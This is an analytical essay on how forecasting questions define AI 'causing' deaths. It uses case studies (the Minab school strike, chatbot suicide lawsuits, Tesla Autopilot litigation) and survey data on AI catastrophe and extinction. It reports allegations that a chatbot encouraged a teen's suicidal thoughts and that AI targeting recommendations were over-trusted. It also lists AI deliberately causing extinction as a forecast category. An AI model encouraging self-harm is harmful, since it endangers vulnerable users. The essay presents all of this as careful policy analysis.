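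It is doubtful that AI made a substantial contribution, because it was the reason for the war but played no part in the fighting. Few people would say that oil killed the soldiers in a war over oil. The Metaculus extinction question requires AI's "substantial involvement", and being the reason for a war may not count. The proximate-cause entry is a No because a government chose to invade. Courts also usually ask whether the harm is of the type that made the conduct risky, and people who worry about releasing a powerful AI model aren't mainly worried that somebody will invade a chip factory. The entry would therefore probably still be a No even if years of warnings from analysts made such a war foreseeable.

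### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A local prosecutor had revised an earlier figure of 168 to 156 in April. The differences don't matter for the forecasting questions described earlier, because all three totals are above the threshold of 100 deaths and below the threshold of 1,000.

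The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in an internal Pentagon inquiry. US databases still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, although satellite images had for years shown a playground, dividing walls and separate entrances. According to the technology news site The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database.

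The US military planned the first day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the school's site among its recommended targets and some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. The sources also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

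To apply the but-for test, we imagine the same day without Maven. Officers working by hand would have started from the same wrong database entry. They could easily have put the school on their list too, which suggests that AI was not a but-for cause.

On the other hand, they would have worked more slowly without Maven, which cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With fewer targets and more time for each, somebody might have looked at a recent image and seen the playground.

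AI could be a but-for cause of the deaths even if the school would have been bombed anyway, because the number of deaths also depended on the hour of the strike. Staff had just begun sending the children home because the war had started, and many parents told reporters they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the missiles. A strike that evening would probably have hit a nearly empty building. Whether slower planning would have moved this target to a later hour is speculation, because nobody outside the military knows how planners set the schedule.

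A full Pentagon report could establish who saw what and when, but it might not settle the but-for question, which depends on what the same officers would have done with different tools.

There is more evidence on substantial contribution, but it is all second-hand. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that officials involved in the inquiry described a cascade of preventable failures that included over-reliance on the technology. The word "contributed" in the title doesn't specify how much. Over-reliance is also something people do, so a resolver would have to decide whether to count it as part of AI's contribution or as a human error instead.

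Earlier accounts gave AI a smaller role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The legal website Just Security reported that a preliminary inquiry had traced the error to outdated target coding. It said investigators were still examining whether an AI-assisted system had played a part, which officials thought unlikely. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear.

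The September account deserves more weight than those from March because its sources had taken part in the inquiry. But those sources are anonymous, and nearly everything about their findings comes from one news organisation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

The dispute over proximate cause is mostly about the human decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told reporters in March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision in this case. If so, that person's order is an intervening act, and a question that requires AI to be "the proximate cause" would almost certainly exclude the deaths.

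Under a foreseeability test, the human order matters less. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have so little time to review each target that mistakes are bound to happen. If hurried approval is foreseeable with such a system, it is like the careless driving in *March v Stramare*, where a driver ran into a parked truck. The human order then wouldn't rule out AI as a proximate cause, though AI wouldn't necessarily be one.

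O'Connor also cites former officials who say the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed. If that is true of Maven at Minab, a question limited to AI malfunctions would exclude the strike, however much AI contributed to it.

### A death that never reached a jury

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide why he died. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury will hear the case.

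In a second lawsuit, a jury would have to weigh competing accounts of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

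The claim about earlier thoughts is a but-for argument, though it isn't decisive even if true. Someone who had been at risk for years might still be alive today if one thing had been different. Scalia made the same point about poison given to a man who is already ill. To apply the test, a jury would have to compare the boy's life with how it would have gone without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

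Under the proximate-cause test, American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends anyone else's responsibility. They have made exceptions for those with a duty to keep a person safe, such as hospitals and jails, and some courts also ask whether the death was foreseeable. If a forecasting question uses the phrase "proximate cause", its resolution implicitly depends on this unsettled law.

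We also can't infer the total number of deaths caused by AI from single cases. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at that rate, about 90,000 users will die by suicide each year even if chatbots have no effect, and many of them will have left long chatbot conversations behind.

If chatbots raised the rate by 2%, they would add 1,800 deaths a year, enough to pass a threshold of 1,000. But a resolver who knew only the statistics and required that chatbots "more likely than not" caused each death would count none of them. The same would be true of any increase that less than doubled the rate.

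### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

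In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Jurors had to answer a question about cause, so this case has the clearest entries of the three. Under Florida's standard instruction, a product defect is a "legal cause" of harm if it contributes substantially to the harm in a direct and natural sequence, and the harm would not have occurred but for the defect. This instruction combines parts of all three tests, which explains the row of Yes entries.

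The jury held Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn drivers adequately. One of the plaintiffs' complaints was that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. A jury could accept that complaint even if the software did exactly what its engineers intended, so the verdict doesn't establish that an AI system malfunctioned.

The percentages divide fault, and the jury could have split it 90 to 10 without changing who was a but-for cause. If there were 1,000 fatal crashes like this one, all 1,000 deaths would count under a but-for question. None would count under a question that requires AI to be "the primary cause", because the driver has the larger share of fault in each crash. Adding up the 33% shares gives 330, but that total has no clear meaning. It isn't the number of people who would have lived with better software, or a sum of probabilities like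 the one FRI planned to use for laboratory leaks, because here nobody doubts where the deaths came from.

### A fleet that kills 1,000 and saves more

Suppose a driverless fleet replaces every human driver in a country and kills 1,000 people over a few years. Human drivers would have killed 5,000 in the same period. Did AI cause 1,000 deaths?

It depends partly on how many people would have died either way. Some pedestrians, for instance, step out too late for any driver to stop. Call the number of such people x. Then:

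killed because of the fleet = 1,000 − x

saved by the fleet = 5,000 − x

net change = (1,000 − x) − (5,000 − x) = −4,000

x drops out of the last line, so accident statistics can give a good estimate of the net change but no information about the but-for count. To find x, somebody would have to judge what a human driver would have done in each crash.

Suppose they do and find that x is 300. Suppose they also find that 200 of the 1,000 deaths resulted from faults in the software and would not have happened with a properly working fleet. We now have four defensible counts, which I compare here with a threshold of 500 deaths:

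| What the resolver counts | Deaths | At least 500? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the fleet killed | 1,000 | Yes |
| Those who would have lived with human drivers | 700 | Yes |
| Those who would have lived with a fault-free fleet | 200 | No |
| The change in total deaths | −4,000 | No |

Comparing the fleet with a fault-free one and comparing it with human drivers are both but-for tests. The first is closest to what a court would do in a lawsuit over defective software, while the second is the natural choice for a question about AI as a technology.

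The net count makes most sense if the question is meant to inform a decision about whether to allow the fleet. A country that banned the fleet because it had "caused 1,000 deaths" would have 4,000 more deaths. Someone who wants to know how often AI systems kill people, or how the public will react when they do, needs the gross count of deaths that happened.

Net counting is a poor choice for questions about catastrophe. Suppose AI-designed drugs save three million lives in the 2030s, and an AI system then kills two million people by poisoning a city. A question about net deaths would resolve No because AI saved a million more lives than it took. A question writer can avoid this by comparing deaths only within one incident or one use of AI, such as driving. This doesn't solve the chatbot problem, where nobody can identify the individual victims and researchers could at most measure a change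 in total deaths.

For many uses of AI, nobody has collected the numbers. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, complained to O'Connor that this is true of military AI. He said that unless armed forces assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations, they can't tell whether the tools make things better or worse. The Minab death toll is a gross count. There is no published estimate of how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without Maven, so the net figure is unknown.

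### Who decides, and on what evidence

A resolver can rely on a court, an official inquiry, the press or a panel of experts, but these sources answer different causal questions and require different amounts of proof.

A civil court decides whether the defendant's product or conduct was a legal cause of the harm, usually on the balance of probabilities. Its language is exact and both sides can challenge the evidence, but the process is slow. The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash, which would be too late for a question that closes in two. Companies can also settle to avoid a finding, as in the Character.AI settlement, and those facing the strongest evidence have the most reason to do so. A question that counts only court findings will therefore miss deaths, perhaps including some of the clearest cases.

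Accident investigators try to prevent future accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board issues a finding of "probable cause" for the crashes it investigates, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Two crashes from March 2018 show how much the wording of these findings can matter.

In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. In Mountain View, California, Walter Huang's Tesla steered into a highway barrier with Autopilot on. The board included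 the software's steering in the probable cause of that crash, along with Huang's distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. A forecasting question that relied on the "probable cause" line would therefore count Huang's death as caused by AI but not Herzberg's, even though Uber's car was meant to drive itself and Autopilot was meant only to assist a driver.

Other official bodies may not consider AI's role at all. A UN fact-finding mission examined the Minab strike for violations of international law. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, published in Gulf News. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. That conclusion helps establish the facts, but a state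 can be responsible for a strike whether or not its officers used software to choose the target. The war crime finding is not binding, and Washington rejects it.

The standard of proof can change the answer even when the causation test stays the same. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a group of deaths would not have happened without AI, a fact-finding body that needs only reasonable grounds could report that AI caused them. A civil jury, which needs more than 50%, could reach the same finding. A criminal jury could not reach it, because it must have no reasonable doubt.

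A panel's one advantage over all of these is that the question writer can ask it exactly what the forecasters were asked, and can ask for a probability. But a panel can't force anyone to hand over evidence, so experts deciding today whether AI caused the deaths in Minab would be reading the same news stories as everyone else.

That difficulty is the main argument for asking whether AI will be "blamed". A resolver can check this in an afternoon by finding a statement that blames AI. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, its creator or moderators are to settle borderline cases in good faith on "the balance of evidence".

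Minab is a useful test case for that wording if we lower the threshold to 150 deaths. There is no public report, but the criteria also allow a major news organisation's account of what investigators found, and Bloomberg has published one. Maven's recommendation seems to involve AI directly enough, and the officials don't blame human error alone. The answer then depends on whether over-reliance on AI was "a primary cause" or one failure among many. Whoever resolves a question about blame therefore still has to rank causes, but can do so from published statements.

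Blame also depends on the latest reporting and on the interests of whoever assigns it, so forecasting blame partly means predicting how those people will word their statements. Someone who relied on Albergotti's article in March would have answered No, and someone reading Torpey in September might well have answered Yes. Armed forces may prefer to blame software, while software companies may prefer to blame officers. A government can also decline to blame anyone. As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had said only that the attack on the school "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base.

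### A trusted judge or a strict clause

Some question writers would rather leave "cause" undefined and name a judge whom forecasters trust. The best argument for this is that nobody can foresee which cases will arise. In 2018 few people would have thought to cover suicides involving chatbots, and a strict clause about "autonomous systems" written that year might have excluded them by accident. A sensible judge can consider what the question was for, and so exclude the case of the builder who fell off the data centre and count the case of the AI alarm that came four minutes before the other one, without a written rule for either. The question also stays short enough to read.

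The cost is that forecasters have to predict the judge. Suppose a forecaster expects at most one of three disasters before the deadline, and has a rough idea of what the judge would say about each:

| Disaster | Her probability | Chance that the judge counts it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war over AI chips | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| A pathogen attack made possible by AI | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |
| An AI system that kills people by itself | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |

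Her forecast should be the sum of the last column, about 3.5%. It would be 8% under a strict but-for clause, since all three disasters would count, and 1% under a clause that requires a direct cause. A later reader can't work out her views about AI from the 3.5% without also knowing how she expects the judge to rule.

After 24 more years of headlines about AI, a judge ruling in 2050 may also have a very different idea of what counts as causing a death from the one forecasters had in 2026. A judge chosen in 2026 may have died by then or be working for an AI company.

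A strict clause avoids most of this and lets readers compare forecasts from different questions. But applying the clause still requires evidence, and even a perfectly drafted but-for clause would leave the Minab strike unresolved today because there isn't enough.

A loose clause may be good enough for a question about 2030 on a platform whose users know the judge. For questions about 2050 or 2100, the strict clause seems better to me, because people who don't know the judge will quote the numbers. The question writer should name the test and the comparison, and rule in advance on a few difficult cases like those in the first table. The judge then has to decide only the facts. The writer should also tell her what to do when the evidence is incomplete, because "No", "Ambiguous" and "count 60% of the deaths" would all be reasonable answers.

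## What published forecasts show when the wording differs

A forecaster who gives two wordings of a question different probabilities should be able to name events that would count under one wording but not the other. A hypothetical forecaster, for example, expects at most one AI-related disaster before 2050. She makes one set of forecasts for a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people and another for human extinction.

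| What happens | At least 1,000 deaths | Extinction | Direct cause? | But-for? | Substantial contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills people by itself | 4% | 0.20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person kills with AI help he could not have done without | 6% | 0.04% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person relies heavily on AI help but would have succeeded anyway | 3% | 0.01% | No | No | Yes |
| AI plays a necessary but trivial part | 5% | 0.01% | No | Yes | No |

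Her forecast for a question is the sum of the rows its causal clause counts. For 1,000 deaths, her forecast is 4% if AI must be a direct cause, 15% under a but-for clause and 13% under a substantial-contribution clause. For extinction, it is 0.20% if AI must be a direct cause and 0.25% under either of the other two clauses.

The but-for clause counts everything the direct-cause clause does, plus the necessary help (6%) and the necessary but trivial part (5%). Those two add up to the whole 11-point gap. For any two clauses A and B:

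P(A) − P(B) = P(only A counts the event) − P(only B counts the event)

Forecasts for 1,000 deaths differ by 5% − 3% = 2 points between the but-for and substantial-contribution clauses, even though the question would resolve differently under the two clauses in cases with a total probability of 8%. Two wordings can therefore get similar forecasts while counting quite different deaths.

For extinction, the largest gap in her forecasts is 0.05 points. The gap is small partly because it can't exceed the larger of the two forecasts, and partly because killing everyone is hard. Hadshar reports that some XPT teams doubted that AI would bother to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places. Faulty hospital software or a hurried targeting decision can kill thousands of people, but it won't reach those places. Most arguments about causation are about these smaller disasters.

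A small gap in percentage points can still be a large ratio. If the forecaster swapped her 0.20% and 0.04% because she thought a person with an AI-designed virus was the most likely route to extinction, her but-for forecast would still be 0.25%, but her direct-cause forecast would be 0.04%, about a sixth as large.

These rules apply to one person's forecasts, but most published figures combine many people's. McCaslin and colleagues report that their superforecasters gave a 6% chance to CX50, in which AI causes more than a million unintended deaths by 2050 and an inadequate response follows. If that happened, they would on average multiply their extinction forecasts by 23. Their average extinction forecast was 0.25%, so this one route seems to contribute 6% × 23 × 0.25% ≈ 0.35%, more than the total. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because one person who would raise a tiny forecast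 by a large factor can dominate an average of ratios.

Prediction markets can be incoherent too. Around the start of 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Both markets had few traders.

FRI checked for a similar mistake in its *Roots of Disagreement* study. Each participant forecast an AI catastrophe, a possible warning sign, and the catastrophe given that sign. Out of 647 sets of answers, Rosenberg and colleagues dropped six that were still contradictory after the participants had a chance to revise them, and another seven that implied a catastrophe was impossible or certain without the sign. Most people who take such a study seriously can evidently keep three related probabilities consistent, but the check didn't cover causal clauses.

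### How much forecasts vary under the same wording

Forecasts can differ widely even when the wording is the same, so a gap between forecasts on differently worded questions may not be due to the wording. In the *Conditional Trees* study, FRI asked two groups about extinction with AI as "a proximate cause". The superforecasters' average was 0.25%, and the average among 11 experts worried about AI was 16.8%, 67 times as high.

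Seven of the eight superforecasters took part in another survey in early 2024, and their figure rose to 0.94%. Two of them had raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes add only half a percentage point to a seven-person average, and most of the remaining increase probably comes from the method. For the later figure, McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of 16 scenarios, separately averaged the extinction forecasts for each scenario, and then multiplied the two.

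The XPT's medians also vary more with the group, the deadline and the death threshold than any plausible change in the causal clause would explain:

| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

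Superforecasters thought catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as extinction by 2100, and 100 times as likely by 2030. Experts thought it was about 4 times as likely by 2100, and about 18 times as likely by 2030.

Small changes in who is counted also move these medians. Of the 88 superforecasters who answered the extinction question, 78 also took a survey after the tournament. According to Hadshar, the median tournament forecast of those 78 was 0.225%, about two fifths lower than the median for all 88. The median for all the experts was 3%, but it was 0.24% for the fifth of them who best predicted other people's forecasts, a group of only five people.

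We can't correct for this by choosing the more accurate group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the questions with known outcomes.

Forecasts on two long-running Metaculus questions fell while their criteria stayed the same. The forecast that a global catastrophe would be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" fell from 30% with 384 forecasters to 25% with 468 by June 2026. The forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity fell from 45% to 30% as the number of forecasters grew from 241 to 329.

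"The Metaculus forecast" depends on the method used to combine individual forecasts, even at a single moment. When lbiii's question about AI reducing the population below 5,000 had 44 forecasters, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. If the mean weighted all forecasters equally, the half with the higher forecasts must have averaged about 37%.

### Questions with different causal clauses

Here is what separates the closest pairs of published forecasts.

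| Pair | Forecasts | What else differs | Does the causal clause explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: catastrophe and extinction by 2100 | 2.13% and 0.38% | Threshold | No sign that the clauses differ |
| Superforecasters on extinction: XPT and *Conditional Trees* | 0.38% and 0.25% | Year, people, median or mean | No, the clauses are nearly the same |
| *Conditional Trees*: a million deaths (CX50) and extinction | 6% and 0.25% | Threshold, deadline, an exclusion for intended deaths, an inadequate response | Nobody can separate its effect |
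| Metaculus: population below 5,000 through AI, and extinction from any cause | 2% and 1% | People, threshold, date of the forecast | No, the gap runs the wrong way |
| Metaculus: the two malfunction questions | 80% and 25% | Severity | No, the clause is the same |
| Metaculus' smaller malfunction question and Manifold's $1 billion market | 80% and 71% | People, deadline, exclusions, how deaths and dollars combine | Nobody can separate its effect |

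CX50 is the only question requiring deaths for which McCaslin and colleagues report the superforecasters' probability. After a filtering round, they chose which of their 75 questions to test in detail, and they left out those with the clearest but-for and "major role" clauses. The 6% is the probability of both the deaths and an insufficient response to them. Metaculus users gave an 80% chance of an insufficient response if AI killed more than a million people. If the superforecasters agreed, they would give the deaths alone about 6% / 0.8 = 7.5%. The difference between a million deaths and nearly eight billion is enough to explain why that figure is so far above their extinction forecast.

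lbiii's Metaculus question on extinction and AI was at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which allows any cause, was at 1% in January 2025, with 1,285 forecasters. This is odd, because removing a requirement about AI should never lower a forecast. The likelier explanation is that different people answered the questions at different times. The questions also have different thresholds, so the forecasts aren't strictly contradictory. A population of 4,000 would satisfy the first question but not the second.

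Forecasters may also enter low probabilities on both questions, since nobody would be around to lose points if they were wrong. A comment quoted in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* half-jokingly recommends that everyone enter the lowest probability the site accepts. The person who quotes it thinks some forecasters take the advice seriously.

A third question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), doesn't mention a cause in its headline, and its forecast was also 2% in October 2025. It assumes that AGI has arrived and covers only five years, so the matching figures don't show that the causal clause has no effect.

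For catastrophes, Metaculus users have answered a chain of questions that we can multiply. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a fall within any five years and allows any cause. It was at 35% in August 2025, with the middle half of forecasts between 10% and 60%. Two months later, users gave a 27% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to an AI failure, which implies:

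0.35 × 0.27 ≈ 9%

That is more than four times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. The Metaculus criteria require the catastrophe to result "principally" from AI, which looks stricter than the XPT's clause and should lower the forecast, but the forecast is again higher. The Metaculus forecast for the same event has also more than doubled from the earlier 3.99% that Hadshar quotes.

Comparing AI's share of the total risk removes some of the effect of general pessimism. The superforecasters' median was 9.05% for a catastrophe of any kind and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, so AI's share was about 24%. The share on Metaculus was similar, at 27%, even though the causal clauses differ a good deal. The simplest explanation is that Metaculus users expect more catastrophes of every kind and that the wording makes little difference to AI's share. However, Metaculus users could also be more worried about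 AI in particular, with the stricter clause cancelling that out.

Extending the chain to extinction gives a different impression. Multiplying the 9% by the 30% chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% of people gives about 2.8%. Another Metaculus question gives a 22% chance that humanity dies out within 20 years of falling below 400 million people, or about 5% of today's population. Multiplying again gives 0.6%, well below the 2% on lbiii's question. The chain requires AI to be the principal cause, whereas lbiii's fine print requires only "substantial involvement" without which the event would not have happened. A stricter clause might produce a gap in this direction and of roughly this size. But the 22% covers population collapses of every kind, and humanity would be likelier to die out if an AI had killed 95% of people than if a war or a plague had. If the chance were 70% instead of 22%,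 the chain would give 2%, the same as lbiii's question.

In one case, we can put rough limits on the effect of removing a causal clause. FRI's question about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 had no such clause, and the 78 superforecasters who answered it gave 1%, up from 0.225% on a question that had the clause but didn't assume AGI. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction through nuclear war, pathogens and natural dangers sum to about 0.09%. If those were the only dangers besides AI, dropping the clause would explain about a tenth of the increase, and the assumption about AGI would explain the rest. But their tournament median for extinction from any cause was also 1%, so dropping the clause could explain the whole increase.

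The Metaculus malfunction questions are easier to interpret because they use the same causal wording and exclusions. Around the start of 2025, forecasters gave 80% to the version with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage and 25% to the one with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The 55-point difference is the probability that at least one malfunction will pass the lower threshold and none will pass the higher one, so it does not reflect any difference in the causal test.

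Manifold's market on $1 billion of losses or 100 lost lives uses a but-for test and has fewer exclusions. Traders gave it a 71% chance by the end of 2030. The Metaculus question had an extra year to run, which could easily account for the nine-point gap between the two forecasts. The Manifold forecast rose by only two points between the 2028 and 2029 deadlines but by 16 between 2029 and 2030, which suggests thin trading.

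### The same people on three routes to extinction

The differences in all these comparisons could come from the people or from the questions. A survey in the *Roots of Disagreement* study avoids this problem by asking the same 22 people for the probability of every route by which AI might cause extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues ran the survey at a participant's suggestion. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, and the questions assume that nothing other than AI causes extinction first. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of economists.

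| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population to below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| AI is in use and well-being is above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
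| AI is in use and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because humans misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

These are medians for each group. Well-being is the median country's average answer when people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, which in 2020–2022 was Bolivia's, at about 5.7. The outcome about halving the population explicitly includes people using AI, so an attack in which people used AI to kill 60% of humanity would count, although the study's opening summary mentions only misaligned AI for this outcome.

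A question that excludes intended deaths, or requires AI to be the direct cause, would not count extinctions that humans bring about on purpose. The concerned group's three extinction medians sum to 15.5%, or 15% without deliberate misuse. For the sceptics, the sum falls from about 0.06% to about 0.03%. This removes about a thirtieth of the concerned group's forecast and half of the sceptics', which roughly doubles the ratio between them. A researcher could therefore make the groups look further apart just by excluding misuse.

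If the question counted only AI that intends to kill everyone, about three quarters of the concerned group's total would remain, and roughly a third of the sceptics'. The sceptics evidently doubt that AI will develop such aims this century, but they find it more plausible that a person will use AI to build a terrible weapon. The survey's example of an accidental extinction is an AI that pursues profit and releases so much carbon dioxide that most of the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The two groups' forecasts for accidental extinction differ by a factor of 300, compared with about 18 for human misuse.

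The route matters more in the concerned group's forecasts of milder outcomes than in their forecasts of extinction. They gave 2% to very low well-being mainly through human misuse and 1% to it mainly through AI itself, so excluding misuse would remove about two thirds of their total. The sceptics' medians of 4% and 2.5% give a similar share. Only the concerned group's forecasts fit the idea that disputes about cause matter less for extinction than for lesser harms. Low well-being isn't the same as 1,000 deaths, and the survey doesn't split forecasts of 1,000 deaths by route.

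Changing the outcome in the question changes the sceptics' forecasts much more than changing the route does. They gave a 7.6% chance to at least one of the six bad outcomes (extinction by any route, a halved population or very low well-being) before 2100, more than 100 times the sum of their extinction forecasts. The concerned group gave 35%, a little over twice the sum of its own extinction forecasts.

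The deadline matters as well:

| At least one of the six bad outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Adding medians gives only rough totals, and some here are clearly off. The 11 outcomes up to 2100 should sum to 100%, but the concerned group's medians sum to 91.5% and the sceptics' to 78%. The sceptics' figures for the three periods in the second table sum to about 40%, although their median for "never" leaves only 30% for those periods. Each group had just 11 people, some left questions blank, and FRI discarded one sceptic's answers on four outcomes because of a mistake in the question. Better data would probably still show a large contrast between the groups but might change the exact fractions.

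The survey also divides extinctions by who intended them, which is only part of a causal test. It doesn't separate misuse in which AI was necessary from misuse that would have succeeded without it, so the results can't show how much a but-for forecast would differ from a substantial-contribution one.

One sceptic in the study changed a forecast after rereading a definition. This person had focused on the condition that a collapse must last a million years and had overlooked that a disaster leading to extinction much later would also count. Partly for that reason, the sceptic raised the forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. The sceptic then worked out that the economic threshold meant the death of at least 85% of humanity, and lowered the forecast to 0.2%. Both corrections concerned the outcome. If a careful forecaster could misread a definition written out in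 full, some people probably misread "cause", which the study left undefined.

### Forecasters who think AI is part of everything

More recent evidence shows that forecasters disagree about the causal link itself. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June round, which asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The summary calls this catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others, and these phrases suggest quite different tests.

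The forecasters considered a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI only assists human workers, and another where it is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people. Experts' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe were:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%.

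The forecasters' written explanations account for some of the variation in those shares. Forecasters with high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Those with low shares rejected that premise and treated wars, pandemics and other dangers as risks in their own right. Two people could expect the same wars and pandemics and still give different answers if only one of them counts any involvement of AI. This is the clearest sign in FRI's published work that how forecasters interpret the causal link affects their numbers, although the summary doesn't estimate by how much.

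Even a clause that counted every catastrophe in which AI played any part could not push a forecast above the any-cause total. In the rapid world, such a clause could raise the median expert's figure by at most half, from 10% to 15%. In the slow world, the 2% forecast is about 30% of a total of roughly 7%, so the same clause could more than triple it. Very loose wording can therefore inflate a forecast by a larger proportion when people expect AI to do less. Stricter wording could take either forecast close to zero.

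The same round included a much smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A direct-cause clause or an exclusion for negligence could rule out many of these events, as the Minab and *Benavides* cases suggest. But the summary doesn't give a probability for each kind of event, so we can't recalculate the 62% under either wording.

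### A survey that ties harm to AI by category

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used no causal clause for deaths. It surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using a three-round Delphi process, in which participants give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks by how likely each was to lead to harm at various levels of severity.

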